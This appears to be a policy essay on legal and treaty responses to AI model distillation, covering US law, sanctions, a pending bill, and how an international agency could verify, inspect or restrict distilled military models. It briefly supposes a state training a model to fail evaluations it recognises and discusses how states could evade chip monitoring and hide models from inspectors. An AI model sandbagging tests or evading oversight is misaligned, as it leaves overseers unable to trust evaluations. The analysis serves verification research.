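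The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by misusing information they were allowed to access. A customer who distils a model in breach of its terms has therefore probably not broken this law, but someone who uses stolen login details is much more likely to have done so. Just Security argues that the law could also cover the fraudulent accounts in the Chinese campaigns. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to apply it to someone who words a prompt so that the model reveals what its provider wanted hidden.

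Even a conviction for how someone got the answers would not determine who may inspect a model trained on them. A Taiwanese news agency reported that the White House, in its April 2026 memo, considered both trade-secret and computer-misuse law inadequate against large-scale extraction (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*).

### When the customer is a foreign state

A foreign state has a further defence, because courts in one country generally can't judge another country's government. The American version of this rule, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, has exceptions for commercial activity and for agreements to arbitrate.

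The Supreme Court held in 1992, in a case about Argentine government bonds, that the commercial exception to immunity depends on what the state did, whatever its reasons. Any company can buy API access, so a defence ministry that bought it in its own name could probably be sued over the contract, even if it wanted the answers for weapons. The ministry would have a stronger claim to immunity if the provider sued over how the country's armed forces trained and used the student.

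Winning in court would not get the provider access to the student either. The Act protects a foreign state's military property from seizure even when a court has ruled against the state. The student would also almost certainly be on that state's territory, so the provider would have to ask the state's courts to enforce an American ruling against the state's army.

In the example, the state could more simply argue that the trading firm was the customer. The provider would have to prove that the firm acted for the government, and the government would hold most of the evidence. Private companies such as DeepSeek have no such immunity, but a judgment against one would not bind the Chinese state.

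### What governments can add

Governments don't need a contract to act. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to supply them with many American goods and technologies. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, and they don't have to show what a particular model learned.

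The president can also impose sanctions under emergency powers. Full blocking sanctions freeze a company's property within American reach and forbid Americans to deal with it. Just Security proposes a gradual approach:

1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List.
2. The president bars American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and sanctions individual executives, engineers and resellers involved in distillation.
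3. If the companies carry on, the president blocks their property and threatens foreign firms that support them.

Each step would come with conditions for lifting it, because the aim is to change the companies' conduct.

The first step can have limited effect, as Zhipu's case shows. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, and American security agencies say it distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude in 2026. Export restrictions can make chips harder to get, but distillation needs few chips, and a listed company can still obtain the models' answers through intermediaries.

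### H.R. 8283 would turn private terms into grounds for sanctions

The main bill on the subject is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. As introduced in April 2026, it would punish a "model extraction attack", meaning the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The person sending the queries must also have done at least one of the following:

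- got round technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls on access
- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- broken terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and timing that matched another model's development schedule. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, officials would consider adding them to the Entity List, and the president could block their property. The government would also have to identify any foreign government bodies that had helped.

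The last item in the list gives providers unusual power, because they could widen the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting their own terms. 何 reports that critics of the bill object to this because such terms differ between companies and change often. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the list could otherwise rest on what AI companies choose to disclose.

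The bill would not give anyone authority over a student model. Its penalties fall on people and organisations, and it gives no one the right to examine the models they trained. It protects only closed models with American owners, so it would do little to help an agency that had to treat every country's declared models alike.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to The Lobby's page of the same name. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the amended bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still calling on the government to pass the bill, in a student political review article titled *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress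 meets in January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes another bipartisan proposal, which would have NIST help companies counter distillation. Such guidance would not give anyone a claim against a student.

### Threats, but apparently no penalties

On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If he meant watermarks in the technical sense, this could be strong evidence, but such a watermark is very unlikely to have come from Claude, because Anthropic marks text only from models it has released since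 August.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the US government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. A month later, Hansen was still asking for Entity List action.

### Should governments impose them?

The best argument for penalties is that technical defences don't change a distiller's incentives. According to Just Security, distillation now has a high expected benefit and almost no expected downside, since a laboratory that loses an account can open another. Sanctions would threaten something harder to replace, such as the laboratory's access to American computing services.

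Fedasiuk agrees that the government should be ready to impose sanctions, but wants it to punish industrial-scale fraud, not distillation itself. Anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data, so he considers a ban unenforceable. He also expects that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

This is a sensible line for sanctions, but it would not close the gap for an agency. A state that bought answers under its own name from a willing provider would have committed no fraud. A rule that covers such a state has to depend on what the state did with the answers.

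The most developed Chinese criticism is Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It accuses the United States of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the Alpaca and Vicuna models with data from OpenAI's GPT models, and nobody called it a threat to national security. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded for training. The paper also points out that no clear legal precedent establishes whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

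The criticism is partly right. Distillation by American developers is well documented, and Henderson and Lemley mention a report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained on data generated by GPT-4, though Google denied training its chatbot on ChatGPT data. But Fudan's main example of an American company using a Chinese model is a poor match, because the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. The argument about hypocrisy also concerns who may fairly complain, and an agency could answer it by applying one rule to American and Chinese students.

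Just Security warns that China could respond to sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. Sanctions could also make a future agency harder to create, because China would have less reason to accept inspections based on evidence that Washington had already used to punish Chinese companies.

### Could a treaty write the terms?

An international agency could not base its claim to authority over the student on private terms. An agreement between two companies can't create a power to inspect a government, and a provider can't give an agency authority over the student that the provider never had. Only states can create that authority, by treaty or within their own territory.

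The terms could still support a claim based on a treaty. A customer who clicked "I agree" to them would find it hard to plead ignorance of a ban on training. They also help with evidence because they require accurate account details and allow the provider to keep and share records of abuse.

States could strengthen this by agreeing to make their providers use set terms. Governments already interfere in these contracts. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain terms to accompany AI models, while Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss having the law void problematic ones. A treaty on distillation could require every contract for a declared model to do the following:

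- ban training any undeclared model on the answers, whether or not it competes with the provider
- make the customer identify whoever finally receives the answers, and bind that recipient to the same terms
- allow the provider to keep the relevant records and give them to the agency
- let the agency enforce these terms itself
- make any government customer waive its immunity from claims under the contract

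The first term would remove the argument that a secret military model competes with nobody. The second would require resellers to keep the records that investigators most need. The third would give providers a clearer basis for cooperating, though privacy law might limit it. The fourth is possible because many legal systems let a contract give an outsider enforceable rights, though it can't impose duties on one.

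In the United States, a federal law implementing the treaty could also settle the conflict with copyright. The objection in the Bright Data case was that state contract law had interfered with federal copyright law. Congress can amend copyright law, so a clause that Congress required would be much harder to attack on this ground. Henderson and Lemley would go further and put the restrictions into legislation, so that public rules rather than companies' preferences distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones.

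Set terms would work best on honest companies and on resellers with a business to lose. They would not bind a laboratory that received the answers from someone who ignored the duty to pass the terms on. They also would not apply to answers already in circulation, or to a public model that people can run without accepting a contract.

Terms of service would have the least effect when the teacher model is domestic, because a government can use it without an account. Even if the government signed a contract with its national provider, it could tell the provider not to enforce the contract. If the teacher is foreign, a government that had accepted a waiver of its sovereign immunity might have to pay damages, but a waiver limited to claims under the contract would not oblige it to let inspectors into a military base.

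## What would an agency need before it could claim a distilled model?

An agency would need the state's consent, a treaty text that covers distilled models, evidence that the model descends from a declared one, access to the model itself, and a remedy. As of December 2026, it would have none of these. States have agreed on consent and treaty texts for other weapons. Evidence and access are harder to get, because a state with a secret distilled model controls most of both.

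### The state has to consent

The basic rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. Under Article 26, parties must carry out a treaty in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. A state that stayed out of the agreement could therefore distil any model it had access to, and the agency would have no legal claim to the distilled model. Members could still put pressure on that state, for instance by refusing to sell it chips.

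A government can also accept inspections without joining a treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

Consent would have to extend to military sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak precedent for that. It requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept inspections voluntarily, at some civilian facilities. An AI agency modeled on the treaty would have no authority over the armed forces of the two countries with the best models. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because every member has the same basic duties and none may use a reservation to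 opt out of an article.

A state can also withdraw from the November 2025 draft treaty by giving 12 months' notice, during which it must remove or disable its large chip clusters. A student model trained below the draft's thresholds would remain in that state.

### The text has to cover the student

An international organisation has only the powers its members gave it. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1996, after the World Health Organization asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law. The court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the organisation could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons but not with their legality. The court accepted that an organisation can have implied powers that it needs to do its job, but found that addressing the legality of nuclear weapons was not one of them.

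The case suggests how a state would resist an agency that stretched its mandate, though it is only an analogy because it concerned a request for legal advice, not an inspection. The agency in the November 2025 draft exists to prevent superintelligence, and the draft defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially raise the risk of creating it. A small model that finds software faults for an army hardly fits that definition. The draft also expressly lets members carry out training runs below its monitored limit "without oversight or approval", and an agency can't claim an implied power that its own treaty rules out.

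The text would therefore have to name distilled models, but the November 2025 draft never mentions distillation. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally doesn't apply to acts that ended before it took effect, so a ban on training with a declared model's answers wouldn't cover a student model trained before then. If the treaty also regulated keeping and running such models, it would cover older students that were still in use.

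A clause covering distilled models could be added later by amendment. Normally an amendment binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and the November 2025 draft does. Its amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, and the council initially consists of the United States and China. Those two states could therefore extend the treaty to distilled models for every member, which might make other states hesitate to join.

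### Evidence has to reach the state, not just the company

The agency would have to show that someone collected the declared model's answers, that someone trained the student model on them, and that the state was responsible. Usage records and tests on the finished model are relevant to the first two points, though both have the weaknesses already described, and the third is a legal question.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts treat much of the text as binding law, although it isn't a treaty. A state's armed forces are part of the state, so their conduct counts as its own. A company's conduct counts mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and state ownership alone isn't enough.

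The International Court of Justice has applied the test of control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it didn't attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses were committed.

Awareness falls well short of this. A government may know what a company is doing because a newspaper reported it or because a foreign official complained, as American officials did in Chengdu in July 2026. It may even approve without having ordered anything. The American security agencies believe that six Chinese companies distilled American models "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Even if they are right, that knowledge doesn't make the campaigns China's own acts.

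A state's knowledge matters much more when a treaty obliges it to stop other people. In 2007, the court held that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it, because its leaders must have known of the danger and didn't use their influence. The November 2025 draft contains such a duty, since members may not permit anyone in their jurisdiction to train above the limits. A similar duty for distillation would let the agency hold a government to account for a company it had merely tolerated, and the Chengdu warning would be evidence that the government knew.

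An army's use of a model is an act of the state, even though downloading a company's finished model does not make the army responsible for how the company trained it. If the treaty required members to declare any derivative model that their armed forces use, nobody would have to prove who ordered the distillation.

The treaty would also need a standard of proof. In a 1949 case about mines that had damaged British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice did not assume that Albania knew of the mines just because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, since a state's control of its territory can prevent others from getting direct proof. An agency could argue that it should be allowed to do the same.

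Treaty drafters can go further and write presumptions into the text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. Such a rule would spare the agency from proving a model's ancestry when a state had refused it access, but it would also penalise a state that refused only to protect a military secret unrelated to any violation.

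### Access, and what the proposed monitoring could see

Inspectors have to find a model before they can test it. In the usual format, a student with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single H100 chip. The November 2025 draft requires states to declare only clusters larger than 16 H100s, so the student could run on undeclared hardware. The draft provides for tests only of models that a member trained in a declared run, and the agency would use the results to adjust its thresholds. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites.

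Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of what monitoring could achieve. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to give largely independent evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

All six are designed for very large projects, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Distilling the student takes less than a week on 16 chips. Many verification methods rely on sampling and estimates, and Baker and colleagues warn that such methods may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. They say inspectors might be able to check a rule that covers 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it. In the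 earlier worked example, the teacher's answers came to 0.04 per cent of the amount of text used to train the base model.

Their table of possible rules includes limits on military models, with the caveat that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. The table has no rule about whose answers a developer may train on.

Baker and colleagues' work is more useful for monitoring the teacher model. The chip features and interception devices could in principle record everything a chip does, which might let inspectors confirm that a declared model never leaves approved hardware and that all its uses are known. That would stop a state from secretly running its own declared model to produce training data. But Baker and colleagues expect states could get round these layers until research makes substantial progress.

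### A remedy has to do something to the model

If the agency proved its case, it would have to decide what to do with the student model. Ordering the state to delete it would achieve little, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

The November 2025 draft offers several responses to a violation: more monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. Taking a few chips from an army does little when the distilled model can run on a single chip. The draft allows protective actions only to prevent superintelligence, so they wouldn't apply to a distilled coding model, and bombing a laboratory over one would be grossly disproportionate anyway.

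Remedies more modest than claiming the model fit better. The agency could require the state to register the model, submit it to regular tests and accept limits on its use. If the state refused, other members could stop selling it chips and access to declared models. Such restrictions would work best against a state that still needed the chips or the access.

### One scenario under five designs

Suppose a member state's cyber command hires a private laboratory to build a model that finds and exploits software faults. The laboratory takes a public base model with 32 billion weights and trains it on 800,000 answers from a declared teacher, using 16 H100s for 5.6 days. The command then runs the student on an isolated network.

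If the teacher model is foreign, the laboratory buys its answers through a trading firm. If it is domestic, the laboratory runs a copy of the country's own declared model. In the third case, the laboratory downloads a published collection of the teacher's answers. The table shows how five possible treaty designs would perform.

| Design | Foreign teacher | Domestic teacher | Published outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
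| Coverage by descent | Covers the student; the provider's records may help prove it | Covers the student; no independent evidence | Covers the student if the laboratory knew the source |
| Reports from provider states | Good source of leads | The suspect reports on itself | Little to report |
| Coverage by tested capability | Covers the student, if inspectors can test it | Same | Same |
| Lower compute limits and chip monitoring | Probably misses the training | Probably misses the training, but might detect the teacher's work | Probably misses the training |
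| Inspection on challenge | Could follow up the provider's report | Needs a whistleblower or intelligence | Needs a whistleblower or intelligence |

**Coverage by descent.** A clause covering anyone who knowingly trained a model on a declared teacher's answers would apply in all three cases, however little compute the laboratory used. With a foreign teacher, the provider's records might show the trading firm's purchases, but the agency would still have to connect the firm to the laboratory. With a domestic teacher, the state would hold all the records. With published outputs, the laboratory would know what it had downloaded, but the clause would also cover every other developer who knowingly trained on the same collection. If 2,000 developers did so, the agency would have authority over at least 2,000 student models, nearly all of them harmless.

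**Reports from provider states.** In most countries, banks must report suspicious payments to a government office even when they can't prove a crime. A treaty could require each provider state to report signs of large-scale distillation. The information would come from outside the suspect's territory, so the suspect couldn't block it. In the scenario, the provider state might report that a trading firm with no software business had bought 8 billion tokens of worked solutions to security problems.

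A report is only a lead, though, and gives the agency no authority over the student. A provider state could use reports to harass a rival, or decline to report an ally. The design fails completely when the teacher is domestic, because it relies on the state to report its own cyber command.

If the treaty defined coverage by tested capability, it would apply to any model that could, for example, break into a standard test network without help. Ancestry and compute would be irrelevant, so the treaty would treat all three cases alike. Hacking suits this approach because success is easy to check.

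Tests are less reliable for most other abilities. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might be dangerous. They quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations can't currently certify a model as safe. A state could also train its student model to fail tests that the model recognised.

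Getting access to the model is the larger problem. The cyber command would have to test its own model and report the result, or let inspectors test it. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil that developers should have to produce positive evidence of safety. Under that rule, a state that refused to provide the evidence would be in breach, but only once the agency knew that the model existed. The threshold could also become far too broad, because once a public model meets it, anyone with a few chips can run a covered model.

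**Lower compute limits and chip monitoring.** Even if the monitored limit were low enough to cover the laboratory's training run, inspectors would have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose a timetable under which authorities would locate clusters of more than 100 H100s within 100 days and clusters of 16 to 100 within two years, but would never register single chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for 6,250 clusters like the laboratory's. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as compute limits fall, monitoring known chips will remain workable but finding hidden ones will become intractable. Lower limits would also bring many university projects under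 inspection.

The design could still help with a domestic teacher model if the data centre housing it ran the interception devices that Baker and colleagues describe. The laboratory would then have to produce the teacher's answers on chips the agency already watched, unless the state had a copy of the weights elsewhere.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory to resolve a doubt about compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten found challenge inspections in six of the eight AI proposals they compared. The two exceptions are *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay, so the proposal with the broadest rule on descent lacks one of the main ways to enforce it.

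Under the November 2025 draft, the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each member would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors.

The draft also requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. As long as China and the United States are the council's only members, each could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule to reach China and the United States, whose armed forces could benefit most from distillation. Even with such a rule, states may not request inspections.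 By 2025, 28 years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, no member had requested one.

Models are also easier to hide than chemicals. An ordinary office network can copy 64 gigabytes in under nine minutes, and the copy fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Chemical residues can survive a clean-up, but an inspector may learn nothing from a wiped disk. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding training logs, stored answers or an engineer who might talk.

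The draft protects people who report violations and offers them asylum, but distilling a model below its thresholds isn't a violation, so an engineer at the laboratory who reported the project would probably get no protection. A clause on descent would give the engineer that protection, but Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably expose small projects, because so few people need to know about them.

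### Should authority follow descent at all?

The argument for descent is based on the source of the student's ability. Compute thresholds are meant to find models that took an enormous amount of computing to create. In a sense the student did, but the provider had already done most of that computing. An agency that counted only the laboratory's 5.6 days on 16 chips would be measuring one of the smallest parts of the total.

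A state can also know in advance whether a rule based on descent applies, because the laboratory's engineers know from the first day whose answers they are using. What the student model can do isn't known exactly until it has been trained.

A descent rule might also deter open use even if it rarely exposed secret use. Chinese military purchasing notices have publicly named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. If a treaty treated such a model as a derivative, a member's armed forces would have to declare it or buy it secretly. Secrecy would make it harder to hire contractors, get technical support and share the model between units.

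Opponents can reply that ancestry is the wrong thing to regulate. Suppose two laboratories build equally dangerous models, one by distillation and the other by reinforcement learning on its own problems. A descent rule would cover only the distilled one, along with a harmless factory chatbot that had learned from the same teacher. It would also encourage developers to stop naming their teachers. Rules on compute or capability avoid these problems. Inspectors count chips or test the model on a task, and don't have to decide how many of a teacher's answers make a model a derivative.

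But those rules have their own problems with evidence. A compute limit low enough to cover the laboratory's training run works only if inspectors can find the chips, and a capability test requires access to the model. The chips, the student model and its test results are all in the suspect state. Supporters of descent can point out that their rule, unlike the other two, can draw on evidence outside the suspect's control when the teacher is foreign, because the provider may still have the purchase records years later.

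This is the best reason to keep a descent rule, but the advantage disappears when the teacher is domestic. And once inspectors can run the distilled model themselves, its capabilities matter more than which teacher it learned from.

A sensible treaty would probably use descent to decide when a state must declare a model or admit inspectors, and capability to decide what restrictions apply. The factory chatbot would then need a declaration at most. The treaty could avoid thousands of pointless declarations by requiring them only for models used by armed forces and intelligence services. That would leave out a company's dangerous model until an army adopted it, but it would suit the problem of secret military use much better than a rule for every developer.

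### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

No agency of this kind could work without the United States and China. In July 2026, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two countries to use planned talks to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

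President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about what the White House called "SI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

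Before the summit, economic officials had also discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Of the five designs, this is closest to the one based on reports from provider states. The two governments could use the new channel to exchange reports of suspected distillation without a treaty or an agency, although neither has said it will.

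Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. The United States had tightened its AI chip restrictions just before the meeting. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed worldwide rules.

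The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

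The pledge would apply to a distilled model as much as to any other, because it concerns how an army uses AI. But it wouldn't restrict the cyber command in the scenario, as long as a person approved each major operation. It also gives neither country a way to check on the other.

Scher and colleagues set out six stages towards their treaty. The first includes a joint declaration by the two leaders on prohibited uses of AI. The second includes secure channels between officials and confidential yearly disclosures about powerful systems. The formal treaty comes in the fourth.

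A rule on descent would also be hard for the United States and China to agree on. The complaints so far concern Chinese companies that distil American models, so Washington might welcome a rule that covers only models distilled from foreign teachers. China would have little reason to accept the rule unless it also covered models distilled from domestic teachers. The United States would then have to declare any military models distilled from Claude or GPT, and perhaps open them to Chinese inspectors.
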